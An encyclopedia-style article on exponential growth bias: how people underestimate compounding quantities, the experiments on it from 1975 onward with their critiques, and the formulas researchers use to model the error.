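# Exponential growth bias in human judgment and forecasting

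## What exponential growth is and what the bias consists of

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage per period. Savings that earn compound interest, unpaid debts, bacteria in a culture, and infections early in an epidemic all grow this way for at least part of their history. When people estimate the future size of such a quantity by intuition, most guess too low, and the shortfall tends to increase with the growth rate and the length of the forecast. Psychologists have studied the error experimentally since 1975. Economists later studied it as one possible reason why households borrow heavily and save little, and the COVID-19 pandemic drew wider attention to it. The bias also matters for forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence, to the extent that such progress compounds.

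### Growth by an amount and growth by a percentage

Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period and appears as a straight line on an ordinary graph. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) gives the example of a writer who adds five pages to a manuscript every day and so has 5 pages, then 10, 15 and 20. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage, called the growth rate, of the amount already there. A colony of 100 cells with a growth rate of 50% per hour gains 50 cells in the first hour and 75 in the second, because it starts the second hour with 150 cells.

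Compounding is growth on earlier growth. A deposit of 100 at 10% interest earns 10 in its first year and 11 in its second, of which 10 comes from the original deposit and 1 from the first year's interest. That extra 1 is the only difference between compound and simple interest after two years, and it is easy to dismiss. A starting value $x_0$ with growth rate $r$ reaches $x_0(1+r)^t$ after $t$ periods if growth compounds, but only $x_0(1+rt)$ if it does not.

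A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. At 7% growth per period, the doubling time is a little over ten periods, whether the quantity is going from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. (Dividing 72 by the growth rate in percent gives a good approximation, here 10.3.) An ordinary axis spaces 100, 200, 300 and 400 equally, while a logarithmic axis spaces 100, 200, 400 and 800 equally. On a logarithmic axis, the quantity therefore rises by the same height in each doubling time, and its graph is a straight line.

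Exponential growth can be slow. A sum of 100 that grows by 1% a year needs about 70 years to double. For 127 years it stays behind a sum that starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, then overtakes it permanently. In everyday speech, people use "exponential" to mean "rapid", which makes the slow early stretch of an exponential process harder to recognise.

### One hundred at 7 percent

*Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the error with 7% growth over ten periods. When asked for the total effect, a substantial fraction of people give an answer closer to 70% than to the true 97%. A person who linearizes, treating growth by a constant percentage as growth by a constant amount, adds 7 to a starting value of 100 ten times and gets 170. With compounding, the value rises to 107, then 114.49, then 122.50, and reaches about 197 after ten periods.

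| Periods | 7% compounding | 7 added each period | Straight-line guess as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 107 | 100% |
| 10 | 197 | 170 | 86% |
| 20 | 387 | 240 | 62% |
| 30 | 761 | 310 | 41% |
| 40 | 1,497 | 380 | 25% |
| 50 | 2,946 | 450 | 15% |

The mistake in reasoning is the same in every row, but the resulting underestimate grows from nothing after one period to 14% of the true value after ten and 85% after fifty. The growth rate matters as much as the horizon. Over ten periods, the straight line gives 120 against a true 122 at 2% growth, and 300 against 619 at 20%. A statement that people underestimate exponential growth "by half" therefore means very little without the rate and the number of periods.

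The size of the error also depends on how the question divides time. Growth of 7% per period is the same as growth of 96.7% per ten periods. Someone who starts from the ten-period figure and adds 96.7 five times reaches 584 at period 50, which is still far too low but closer than the 450 reached by adding 7 fifty times. Levy and Tasoff (2016) include this effect in their account of the bias in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. In their account, dividing time more finely leaves more compounding to neglect, which makes the error larger. The error also depends on which increase a person extends. Someone who has watched the series up to period 10 may extend its latest increase, about 13, rather than its first, 7. That gives 325 at period 20, compared with 240 from the first increase and a true value of 387.

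Teichman and Zamir open with an old illustration of the bias, a legend from Ibn Khallikan's biographical dictionary. The inventor of chess asks his ruler for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time up to the sixty-fourth. The ruler reproaches him for asking so little, then discovers that the total, $2^{64}-1$ or about 18 quintillion grains, is more than all the wheat in the world.

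### Growth that slows down and growth that speeds up

Real quantities rarely keep the same growth rate forever. Bacteria exhaust their nutrients, and a virus spreads more slowly once most potential hosts are immune. Such a process is usually modeled as logistic growth, an S-curve that starts out nearly exponential and flattens as it nears a limit. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, remark that most or all of the standard examples of exponential growth face such a limit, so a logistic model may suit them better over the long run.

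Growth can also be faster than exponential. In super-exponential growth, the growth rate rises over time, so the doubling time shrinks.

The table below follows three quantities that all start at 100 and grow by roughly 7% in the first period. The S-curve has a limit of 2,000. The exponential grows by 7% every period. The super-exponential growth rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each period, from 7% in the first to 11.9% in the fiftieth, which cuts the doubling time from ten periods to about six.

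| Periods elapsed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 100 | 137 | 188 | 338 | 572 | 1,216 |
| Exponential | 100 | 140 | 197 | 387 | 761 | 2,946 |
| Super-exponential | 100 | 142 | 205 | 462 | 1,139 | 9,097 |

After five periods the three values lie within 4% of one another, and the straight line, at 135, is only slightly lower. With ordinary measurement error, you couldn't tell which curve the data came from. After fifty periods the largest value is more than seven times the smallest.

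This limits what one can call a bias. If a researcher states in an experiment that growth continues at 7%, the correct answer is 2,946 and anything much lower is a mistake. Outside the laboratory, the forecaster also has to guess the future growth rate. Teichman and Zamir, who think the bias is widespread and harmful, acknowledge that people often dispute whether a given process is exponential at all. If the process turns out to follow the S-curve in the table, a forecast of 1,216 was exactly right, and a forecaster who compounded correctly at 7% was too high by a factor of 2.4. If it turns out to be super-exponential, that forecaster's answer was less than a third of the true value, even though they did not make the error this literature describes.

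### Too low, in a straight line, and with consequences

The word "systematic" in the definition distinguishes a bias from mere inaccuracy. People who do hard arithmetic in their heads will make errors, but if their answers scatter evenly around the correct one, there is no bias, however wide the scatter. Levy and Tasoff tested for systematic error in an online sample of 569 Americans, whom they paid for accuracy and allowed to use calculators or any other help. On the questions where neglect of compounding should push answers down, the most common answer was the correct one, presumably from people who used a calculator, but the median answer was still about 30% too low.

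Some definitions of the bias include an explanation for the error as well as its direction. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as a tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, define it in much the same way, and Levy and Tasoff describe it as partly neglecting compounding. It is safer to separate three claims that writers on the subject often combine: that people guess too low, that they guess as if growth were linear, and that they act on the wrong guess.

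Comparing people's answers with the correct ones can show that they guess too low, but not why. Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetic problems, where a person knows that the task is to multiply by 1.07 ten times but cannot do it mentally, from conceptual problems, where the person does not realize that this is the task. A calculator helps only with the arithmetic problems.

The evidence suggests that some people project exponential growth as a straight line, but many do not. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, about a third of the participants (184 of 561) gave answers that fitted complete neglect of compounding. Only 23 were fully accurate, and most of the others allowed for some compounding, but too little. Teichman and Zamir report an experiment in which Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked participants to describe their thinking. About a third had multiplied the growth rate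 by the number of periods. Others had done that and then added an amount, usually too small, and some had more or less guessed.

People can also underestimate exponential growth without extrapolating in a straight line. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe people as applying a constant growth factor that is too small. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argues that people's answers fit a polynomial better, a curve that eventually rises less steeply than any exponential. In the 7% example, someone making the first error might compound correctly but at 5%, while someone making the second might count interest on the deposit and interest on that interest but go no further, which produces a quadratic curve.

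| How the person reasons | After 10 periods | After 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 7 each period | 170 | 450 |
| Compounds, but at 5% | 163 | 1,147 |
| Counts interest on interest once | 192 | 1,050 |
| Compounds at 7% (correct) | 197 | 2,946 |

The person who compounds at 5% gives a lower estimate than the person who draws a straight line at ten periods, but a higher one at fifty. A single estimate at one horizon can therefore show that someone is too low, but not how they reasoned. The difference matters in practice because a person who does not realise that growth compounds needs a different remedy from one who does but underestimates how fast.

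Most of the evidence on whether people act on their wrong guesses comes from household finance. Stango and Zinman found that more-biased households borrow more, save less and favour loans with shorter maturities, after controlling for many household characteristics. Levy and Tasoff found that going from ignoring compounding completely to accounting for it accurately is associated with 55 to 90% more accumulated assets among people of similar income, education and age. In *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) likewise predict retirement savings from survey answers in a nationally representative sample. All three results are associations. They fit the idea that misjudging compound interest leads people to save less, but they would also appear if a third trait, such as general indifference to money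 matters, caused both.

People who make an error on a test may not make it in a real decision. A borrower can look up the total repayment or ask someone, and Stango and Zinman report that more-biased households use financial advice more and benefit more from it. But people generally seek help only if they suspect their first guess was wrong. Cordes and colleagues tested business students on fourteen household-finance questions and found that the students strongly overestimated the accuracy of their intuitive answers.

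## Experiments on extrapolating a growing quantity, 1975 to today

The psychologists who first studied exponential growth bias used extrapolation tasks. They showed people a few past values of a growing quantity and asked for a later one, without stating the growth rate. In questions about savings, by contrast, people are usually told the interest rate. The experimenters compared each guess with a benchmark answer, the value they counted as correct. The early evidence for the bias therefore depends on the benchmark answers, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether those were correct.

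### A pollution index in 1975

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first of these experiments in 1975. In one problem, participants read a pollution index for each year from 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and then estimated the index for 1979. Wagenaar and Sagaria had produced the numbers by rounding values of $y = e^x$, where $x$ is 1 for 1970 and rises by 1 each year, so each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before. They put the benchmark answer for 1979, based on the same function, at 25,000.

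Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half of that. Two-thirds gave less than a tenth (under 2,500), according to Teichman and Zamir.

It is easy to arrive at an estimate that low. The index rose by 4, then 13, 35 and 93. A person who extends the last increase for five more years reaches 613. Someone who notices that the increases are also growing, the last one by 58, might add 151, 209, 267, 325 and 383 and reach 1,483, still far below the benchmark. To get into the tens of thousands, one has to see that the ratio between neighbouring values stays roughly constant.

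Participants guessed worse with graphs than with numbers. Wagenaar and Sagaria summarised the answers with a two-parameter formula, one parameter being the share of the exponent that people take into account. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that for most participants this share was about 20% with numbers and about 4% with graphs. Someone who takes 20% of the exponent into account would continue the pollution series at about 22% growth a year instead of 172%. Participants who filled in the missing years one at a time did no better, because they used the same multiplier at every step and it was also too small.

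### What five numbers leave open

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the 1975 study seriously flawed and warned researchers against citing it without reading it. Researchers had cited it at least 320 times by January 2022, and citations became more frequent after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

One flaw is an arithmetic error, since the tenth power of $e$ is 22,026, not 25,000. Correcting it changes little. Half the benchmark drops from 12,500 to 11,013 and a tenth of it from 2,500 to 2,203, so only participants whose answers fell between the old and new cutoffs would change category. Because the printed numbers are rounded, their average ratio from 3 to 148 is 2.65, and compounding at that ratio gives about 19,300 rather than 22,026. By 1977, Timmers and Wagenaar were using 22,026 for the same five numbers.

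The other, more serious objection is that nothing in the problem told participants that pollution grows exponentially. Jones had already argued in 1979 that no continuation of a series is the correct one unless the experimenter states the rule behind it. The table shows four curves for the pollution index, with values rounded to whole numbers.

| Curve | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
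| Best-fitting quadratic | 8 | −1 | 18 | 66 | 143 | 955 |
| S-curve with a limit of 2,000 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 55 | 148 | 1,869 |
| Quartic through all five points | 3 | 7 | 20 | 55 | 148 | 4,353 |
| Exponential | 3 | 7 | 20 | 55 | 148 | 22,026 |

The quadratic fits only roughly, but the other three curves reproduce the printed numbers exactly. A quartic has terms up to $x^4$, and a polynomial of at most that degree can always be fitted through five points. To continue it by hand, one takes the differences between neighbouring values (4, 13, 35, 93), the differences between those (9, 22, 58), then the next row (13, 36) and the last (23). Keeping the 23 constant and adding back up through the rows gives the next values as 358, 767, 1,480, 2,625 and 4,353.

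The five numbers are compatible with any value for 1979. The product $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)(x-5)$ is zero in each of the five years and 15,120 in 1979, so adding a multiple of it to the quartic can raise or lower the forecast by any amount without changing the known values.

Unlike most such curves, the S-curve $y = 2000/(1 + 12.5 \times 2.82^{5-x})$ is not contrived. It describes pollution that rises steeply and then levels off, perhaps because a government intervenes. A participant who expected this would have reasoned well and answered about 1,900, but would have been counted among those who missed the benchmark by more than a factor of ten.

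The exponential accounts for the whole series with one constant ratio, so anyone who spots the ratio has a good reason to prefer it to a quartic with five coefficients. That makes 22,026 a defensible answer, and probably the best one if the question is a number puzzle. If the question is about pollution, a much lower answer need not be a mistake. In later experiments, Wagenaar and Timmers reduced the ambiguity by adding that nothing would stop the trend, or that the process would go on uninhibited. This ruled out government action, but participants still weren't told that the percentage growth would stay the same.

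### The same growth in different forms

Some follow-up experiments are less open to the objection that participants may doubt the growth will last, because they compare guesses about the same growth presented in different forms. Participants who have that doubt should have it in every form, so if the guesses differ, something about the presentation is affecting them.

Timmers and Wagenaar inverted growing series into falling ones. A rising crime rate, for example, can be expressed as a shrinking interval between crimes, and rising prices as a fall in the litres of petrol a dollar buys. The counterpart of the pollution series runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the exponential answer five years later is 3. Thirty-five students in Utrecht saw 21 falling series and had 30 seconds to respond to each, with instructions to estimate by intuition rather than by formula. One group predicted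 the value five years on. The other estimated when the series would reach a given level and was even more accurate.

In the first group, the best quarter of the students gave the exponential answer. The median student took account of 54% to 65% of the exponent, compared with about 20% for rising series. The weakest quarter did no better than people had done with rising series. Timmers and Wagenaar attribute the improvement to the narrower range of possible answers. When a falling series stops at 403, the answer has to lie between 403 and zero, and the numbers shown have already covered most of the distance. When a rising series stops at 148, the answer is about 150 times larger than any number shown.

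This result counts against the idea that people guess low on rising series only because they sensibly expect growth to slow. Someone who expects the growth in crime to slow must also expect the interval between crimes to shrink less quickly, so their guesses should be just as far from the exponential answer in both versions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparison is between two experiments with different participants, and the group that predicted values was small.

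The results for falling series are also hard to explain with simple accounts of how people extrapolate. The last drop, from 1,097 to 403, is 694, so a straight line continuing it falls below zero within a year. The students instead guessed too high on steeply falling series. Given the fitted values for the median student, a typical guess in the example would be about 10, where the exponential gives 3. A quadratic is even further off, because the one that best fits the five falling numbers turns upward and reaches about 71,000 by 1980.

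Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked which curve would reach the edge of the graph first. The two always reached it at the same time, but in 67% of the choices, the students picked the curve that changed most early on over the one that started slowly and steepened later. This preference was strong for sharply bent curves and absent for the flattest ones.

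Wagenaar and Timmers found in 1978 that people's estimates fell further short of exponential growth when they saw more numbers from the series. They gave 128 psychology students in Leiden 20 seconds for each problem. Some saw the stretch from 3 to 148 as three numbers (3, 20, 148), others as five, and others as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). The students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven.

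If the students had been fitting the simplest polynomial through the points, their answers would have risen as they saw more numbers, from 737 with three to 2,625 with five and 4,035 with seven. The exponential gives about 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted that the answers would fall instead, because they thought that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as more numbers fill the same stretch. But when they fitted their formula to the answers, sensitivity to the growth rate was close to zero in all three groups. Widely spaced numbers had given students a general feeling that "it is going to be a large number" without improving their understanding of the growth.

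The benchmark of 8,100 in this experiment is again debatable. It lies four steps beyond the last number, but someone who reads five yearly values and must extrapolate five more years would naturally take five steps, to 22,026. The difference between the groups doesn't depend on which figure is right.

In three experiments published in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers also replaced the numbers with a display of duckweed spreading over a pond. As with printed numbers, people extrapolated worse when they saw more stages of the growth.

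### Prices at 70% inflation

In 1983 Gideon Keren reported experiments that removed the ambiguity by stating the growth rate. Participants in Canada read what an object had cost in each of the last four years: $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00. In one condition they also read that inflation had been 70% a year. They then estimated the price after another 13 years at the same rate.

The correct answer is $3 \times 1.7^{13}$, or about $2,971. The median guess was $20.70, less than a hundredth of that. Nobody can defend these low guesses as forecasts of an S-curve, because the question fixes the rate for all 13 years. The task is close to a worst case, though. At 13% inflation, the other rate Keren used, a price rises only about fivefold in 13 years, which leaves far less room for error.

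Keren mainly wanted to study the effect of experience. The Canadians had known only low inflation in the preceding years, so he also tested people in Israel, where prices had been rising fast. The Israelis also underestimated, but by less, and a further experiment after Israel had changed its currency gave the same result. By Keren's fitted values, the Israelis took more of the growth rate into account than the Canadians did, whereas the Leiden students given three numbers had only been more willing to write down a large answer.

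Living with inflation may teach people something about compounding, though apparently not enough to eliminate the bias. But Keren could not randomly assign people to live in a high-inflation country, and Canadians and Israelis differ in other ways that might affect their answers.

In a 1984 note, Jones disputed Keren's account of how people extrapolate such a series. He fitted a quadratic to the four prices, $0.2025x^2 - 0.2235x + 0.6425$, with $x$ running from 1 to 4. It gives $0.62, $1.01, $1.79 and $2.99, which are very close to the prices shown. For the year in question it gives $55.40, much nearer to the median guess than $2,971 is. Jones concluded that people see a quadratic in the series and continue it imperfectly. He added that people used to high inflation should have learned to guess above this curve, and the Israelis did, while the Canadians guessed below it.

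The $20.70 is weaker support for a quadratic than it may seem. The last price increase was $1.24, and adding that amount 13 times gives $19.12, which is closer to the median guess than Jones's curve is. But Jones had other evidence from a range of series, in which guesses had consistently fallen a little below the best quadratic.

Keren (1984) replied in the same issue, in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, that Jones had made his prediction about the Israelis after the fact, and that the exponential formula led to the same conclusion if the line of comparison was shifted slightly. The quadratic also has three fitted numbers, one more than the exponential formula. Keren wrote that neither his data nor Wagenaar's were enough to decide between the models, and that doing so would require different experiments. He and Jones agreed that guesses were far too low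 and that experience with inflation raised them.

### Economic growth for experts and laypeople

The inflation task showed people a series of prices as well as the rate. The four experiments in Christandl and Fetchenhauer's *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (2009) instead asked for the total effect of a given annual growth rate over a long period. Both laypeople and experts clearly underestimated it at every rate above 1%, though experts came closer. Incentives for accuracy made no difference, which suggests the low answers did not come from a lack of effort.

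The economics site Econlib (2009) quotes some of the figures, including a case in which the true increase was 238.64%. In that case, 88.9 to 92.1% of participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15% answered between half and twice the true value (119% to 477%).

A quantity that grows 5% a year increases by 238.64% in 25 years. If the question used those terms, a person who ignored compounding would multiply 5 by 25 and answer 125%, which falls inside the band. In that case, most participants must have guessed less than 125%, which neglect of compounding can't explain.

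The blogger at Econlib offers another explanation, that non-economists are pessimistic about the economy. Pessimism could play some part, since guesses improved when Christandl and Fetchenhauer presented the same problem as a financial investment. But they improved only slightly, and the answer follows from the stated growth rate whether or not one expects the economy to achieve it.

### Dots on a graph

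Stating the growth rate gives a question a definite correct answer, but it does not test how people read growth from data, which the early experiments studied. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) returned to that question with 521 participants and better controls. Participants looked at scatterplots and extended the trend by pointing to a position or giving a number. The data followed a straight line or an exponential curve, with varying amounts of random scatter, and the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic.

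Participants extended straight lines precisely and with almost no bias, but they underestimated noisy exponential growth. General caution about placing a point far outside the visible range is not a sufficient explanation, because it would also have lowered the guesses for rising straight lines. Discomfort with large numbers is not sufficient either, because participants underestimated exponential growth whether they pointed or gave a number.

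To explain the errors, Ciccione and colleagues added a bias to an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible inference from the data. The model matched people's answers if it occasionally misclassified a noisy exponential as a quadratic. This revives Jones's idea in a milder form, in which people see a quadratic only some of the time.

The mistake is easy to make. If a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 10% per period, a quadratic that matches it at the start, after five periods and after ten stays within 1% of it over those ten periods. A few percent of noise therefore hides the difference until the curves separate after the tenth period.

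| Periods | 10% growth | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 161 |
| 10 | 259 | 259 |
| 20 | 673 | 568 |
| 30 | 1,745 | 1,025 |

The scatterplot experiments partly support Hamann's objection. Part of what looks like an inability to extrapolate exponential growth is uncertainty about which curve the data follow. Participants also underestimated less when they saw a smooth exponential curve instead of noisy dots, as one would expect if the noise had made them unsure of the curve.

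Uncertainty doesn't explain why the errors went in one direction, because people who are merely unsure should sometimes mistake an exponential for a steeper curve. At least part of the error seems to come from misreading the graph. Participants underestimated less when the graph had a logarithmic axis, and those who knew more mathematics also underestimated less. A reasonable expectation that growth slows down could produce underestimates too, but it wouldn't explain the effect of the axis, because changing the axis adds no information about the future.

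### Tasks with a single correct answer

A question about growth has one correct answer if it gives the starting value, a constant growth rate and the number of periods. A doubling time can replace the growth rate, as in some of Schonger and Sele's problems. Past values alone, however many are given, don't determine a single correct answer.

| Task | What participants know | One correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
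| Pollution index, 1975 | Five past values | No |
| Falling series, 1977, and more data points, 1978 | Past values, and that nothing interrupts the trend | No, but comparisons between presentations are informative |
| Inflation with a stated rate, 1983 | Past prices, a constant rate and the number of years | Yes |
| Long-run economic growth, 2009 | A constant rate and the number of years | Yes |
| Scatterplots, 2022 | Past values, often noisy | No, but straight lines serve as a control |

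The underestimate appears in every row, including the two with an indisputable benchmark. Hamann's critique is therefore a good reason to stop quoting the 90% figure from 1975 as a measure of how badly people reason, but it does not refute the bias.

Stated-rate questions also have a weakness, because they mix arithmetic problems with conceptual ones, as Cordes and colleagues put it. Extrapolating by pointing requires no calculation, but participants have to work out the curve. No single experiment described here removes both difficulties. The case for a real bias rests on people guessing too low in both kinds of task, though possibly for different reasons.

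## Formulas for the error and explanations of its causes

Researchers have written several formulas to describe the answers people give to growth problems. Each has one or two adjustable numbers, which researchers set to match a person's answers as closely as possible. They can then use these numbers to compare people and tasks. If no setting of the numbers reproduces the answers, that can also be evidence against the formula's explanation of how people reach them.

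### Three formulas

Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula from 1975 is the oldest. As Timmers and Wagenaar write it, a person who sees the series $y = e^{bx}$ continues it as if it were

$$\hat{y} = (\alpha e^{\beta b})^x$$

Here $x$ is the number of periods, and the series grows by the factor $e^b = 1+r$ in each period, where $r$ is the growth rate. The hat marks a perceived value. The parameter $\beta$ is the share of the exponent that the person takes into account, about 0.2 for rising series of numbers. The multiplier $\alpha$ does not depend on the growth rate, and *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes it as a willingness to produce large numbers. An unbiased person has $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

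Levy and Tasoff quote the formula as $\alpha x_0(1+r)^{\beta t}$, where $x_0$ is the starting value and $t$ is the number of periods. This version multiplies by $\alpha$ only once, whereas Timmers and Wagenaar's version multiplies by $\alpha$ in every period. The two agree if $\alpha$ is 1 but can otherwise differ greatly. Timmers and Wagenaar call $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0$ "not unusual" for rising graphs. In their version, a person with these values multiplies by 1.1 in every period, whatever the true growth rate, and after 30 periods reaches 17.4 times the starting value. This is correct for 10% growth but far too low for 50%. In the version Levy and Tasoff quote, the same values give only 1.1 times the starting value. A fitted $\alpha$ therefore can't be interpreted unless one knows which version it belongs to.

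Stango and Zinman brought the idea into economics and kept only the parameter in the exponent:

$$\hat{x}_t = x_0(1+r)^{(1-\theta)t}$$

The parameter $\theta$ measures the size of the bias, from 0 for no bias to 1 for someone who sees no growth. It equals $1-\beta$ in the older formula with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. The bias shrinks the exponent, which has the same effect as shortening the time, so a person with $\theta = 0.5$ who is asked about 30 periods gives the correct answer for 15.

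Levy and Tasoff's formula mixes compound and simple interest. For a constant growth rate, their 2012 working paper gives it as

$$\hat{x}_t = x_0\left[(1+ar)^t + (1-a)rt\right]$$

where $a$ (they write $\alpha$) is the person's accuracy. At $a = 1$ the formula gives the correct value, and at $a = 0$ it gives the straight line $x_0(1+rt)$. In between, it is as if part of the interest went under a mattress. Suppose 100 earns 10% a year and $a$ is one half. In the first year, 5 of the 10 in interest stays in the account and 5 goes under the mattress. In the second year the account, now 105, grows by 5% to 110.25, and another 5 goes under the mattress. The perceived total is 120.25, compared with 121 for compound interest and 120 for simple interest.

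For two periods, Levy and Tasoff's formula multiplies out to $1 + 2r + a^2r^2$. A person with an accuracy of one half counts the ordinary interest in full but only $a^2$, a quarter, of the interest on interest, and so arrives at less than 120.50, the midpoint between the simple-interest and compound-interest results. With more periods there is also interest on that interest, of which the person counts $a^3$, an eighth. The formula therefore gives lower values than a weighted average of the two results, although Levy and Tasoff's summary, that a fraction of the asset compounds while the rest earns simple interest, can sound like one.

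### Growth of 10% for 30 periods

A quantity that grows by 10% per period reaches 17.4 times its starting value after 30 periods. A person who assumes linear growth expects it to reach 4 times its starting value. The table gives the perceived multiple under each formula. The exponent weight is 0.2 in the oldest formula, and the parameters are one half in the other two.

| | 1 period | 10 periods | 30 periods | 50 periods |
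|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.10 | 2.59 | 17.4 | 117 |
| Straight line | 1.10 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Levy and Tasoff, $a = 0.5$ | 1.10 | 2.13 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Stango and Zinman, $\theta = 0.5$ | 1.05 | 1.61 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Stango and Zinman's formula gives almost the same answer as a straight line at 30 periods, but a much lower one at 10 and a much higher one at 50. To match the line exactly, the exponent weight would have to be 0.73 at 10 periods, 0.48 at 30 and 0.38 at 50. So no fixed weight can describe people who ignore compounding, and Levy and Tasoff classify about a third of Americans that way.

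The bottom row is far lower than the others because its weight of 0.2 comes from a different task, in which Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to work out the growth from a few numbers that nearly tripled each year. It would be a mistake to apply this weight to a savings account. Someone who has just read that the rate is 10% and answers 1.8 after 30 periods has counted less than a third of the simple interest.

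### The error after one period

Levy and Tasoff's first objection to the older formula is that it predicts an error even in a forecast for a single period. If 100 grows by 10%, it is 110 after one period. Nothing has compounded yet, so someone whose only mistake is to neglect compounding should get this right. But with a weight of 0.2, the older formula predicts an answer of 101.9. In their sample, three-quarters of participants gave exactly the right answer for a single period.

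A larger $\alpha$ doesn't fix the formula. Setting it to 1.079 raises the one-period answer to 110 at 10% growth, but then the formula gives 109 at 5% growth, where the answer should be 105. In Levy and Tasoff's own formula, the two parts add up to $1 + r$ after one period, however accurate the person is.

The objection is sound for questions that state the growth rate, but much weaker against the experiments for which Wagenaar and Sagaria wrote their formula. Participants in those experiments had to judge the rate themselves, and those who filled in a series year by year already gave too low an estimate for the first year. An error after one period would be expected if people multiply by too small a factor, as Wagenaar and Timmers think.

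The formulas also give different predictions for falling quantities. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years. A person who ignores compounding subtracts 10 points five times and gets 50%, which is too low. The older formula with a weight of 0.2 gives 90%, which is too high. Levy and Tasoff's participants guessed too low, as their formula predicts, but Timmers and Wagenaar's students guessed too high on steeply falling series.

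The steepness of the fall may account for some of this conflict. The counterpart of the pollution series falls by 63% a year, and over five years Levy and Tasoff's formula with $a = 0.5$ takes it well below zero. People estimating the time between crimes would not give a negative number. When a quantity is growing, their formula also can't produce an estimate below linear growth, but some people's estimates are that low. In Keren's inflation task, simple interest of 70% for 13 years turns $3 into $30.30, and the median guess was $20.70. Each formula works best for the kind of question its inventors asked.

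### Random growth and the typical outcome

Levy and Tasoff's full formula allows a different growth rate in each period. It multiplies the factors $1 + ar_s$ for all periods $s$ and adds the simple interest $(1-a)r_s$ from each. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% turns 100 into 99, but someone with $a = 0$ thinks the two cancel. Over many gains and losses, the same mistake can make a losing investment seem profitable.

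Ensthaler and colleagues tested this with an asset whose price starts at 10,000 and either rises by 70% or falls by 60% in each of 12 periods, with equal chances. They asked 69 students in Berlin to choose one of five price ranges and paid them €20 if the price in a computer simulation ended in the chosen range. The most popular choice, with 43% of the students, was 12,800 to 19,200. Only 6% chose the lowest range, up to 6,400, although the price ends there about 80% of the time. Choosing that range was worth €16.12 on average, compared with €2.07 for the students' choices.

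The lowest range is best because one rise and one fall together multiply the price by 1.7 × 0.4, or 0.68. Six of each leave 989, the median, so the price is equally likely to end above or below it. The mean is much higher, at 17,959, because the average change is a 5% gain, compounded twelve times. A few extremely lucky paths raise the mean, including the one path in 4,096 that rises every time and ends at about 5.8 million. The price finishes above 10,000 only if it rises at least eight times out of twelve.

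A person who ignores compounding adds 5% of the starting value twelve times and gets 16,000. This person also assumes that equally frequent gains and losses balance out, and so takes 16,000 as both the average and the typical result. Ensthaler and colleagues call the second mistake skewness neglect, because the person overlooks the long tail of rare, very high outcomes. They count it as part of exponential growth bias, but it often leads people to guess too high, so it does not fit the bias defined as systematic underestimation.

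That reversal makes random growth a good test of whether people are merely cautious about large numbers, since they would then guess low everywhere. Ensthaler and colleagues asked 127 students for the most likely price of each of four assets after 12 periods, with every asset starting at 100. They paid a student €20 if at least one of 100 simulated prices came within 1 of the student's answer. For these assets, the most likely price is also the median.

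| Change in each period | Correct answer | Straight-line answer | What the students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.89 | 160 | 87% guessed too high |
| +40% or −30% | 88.58 | 160 | 70% guessed too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 178.97 | 160 | 57% guessed too low |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | 89% guessed too low |

The errors in every row are in the direction the straight-line answer predicts, although the 57% is not statistically distinguishable from half. The first three assets have the same average growth and differ only in how much their prices swing. The students' answers varied a lot, so the results support the predicted direction more than the exact figures.

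Experience over a few rounds helped only a little. In another experiment, students made ten choices per round between the volatile asset and a fifty-fifty chance of winning €5. The asset paid only if its price ended above a threshold, and the thresholds at which a student still chose it showed where the student thought the median was. No student identified the median correctly in the first round. Students saw one sample result after each round, but 86% still put the median too high in the fifth.

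Another group of 60 students first read a page that worked through two periods and listed the chance of winning at each threshold. In the first round, 70% of them chose correctly. The page practically contained the answer, so this was an easy test of understanding, but the result shows that the other students' errors were not due to the format of the choices or a taste for risk.

Longer horizons made the error worse. Ensthaler and colleagues asked 58 students in London, who had calculators throughout, about a price that rose by 21.2% or fell by 18.9% in each period. Over 14 periods, 55% to 69% of the students overestimated the median, depending on the round. Over 140 periods, 79% to 93% did, and almost everyone also expected too narrow a range of outcomes.

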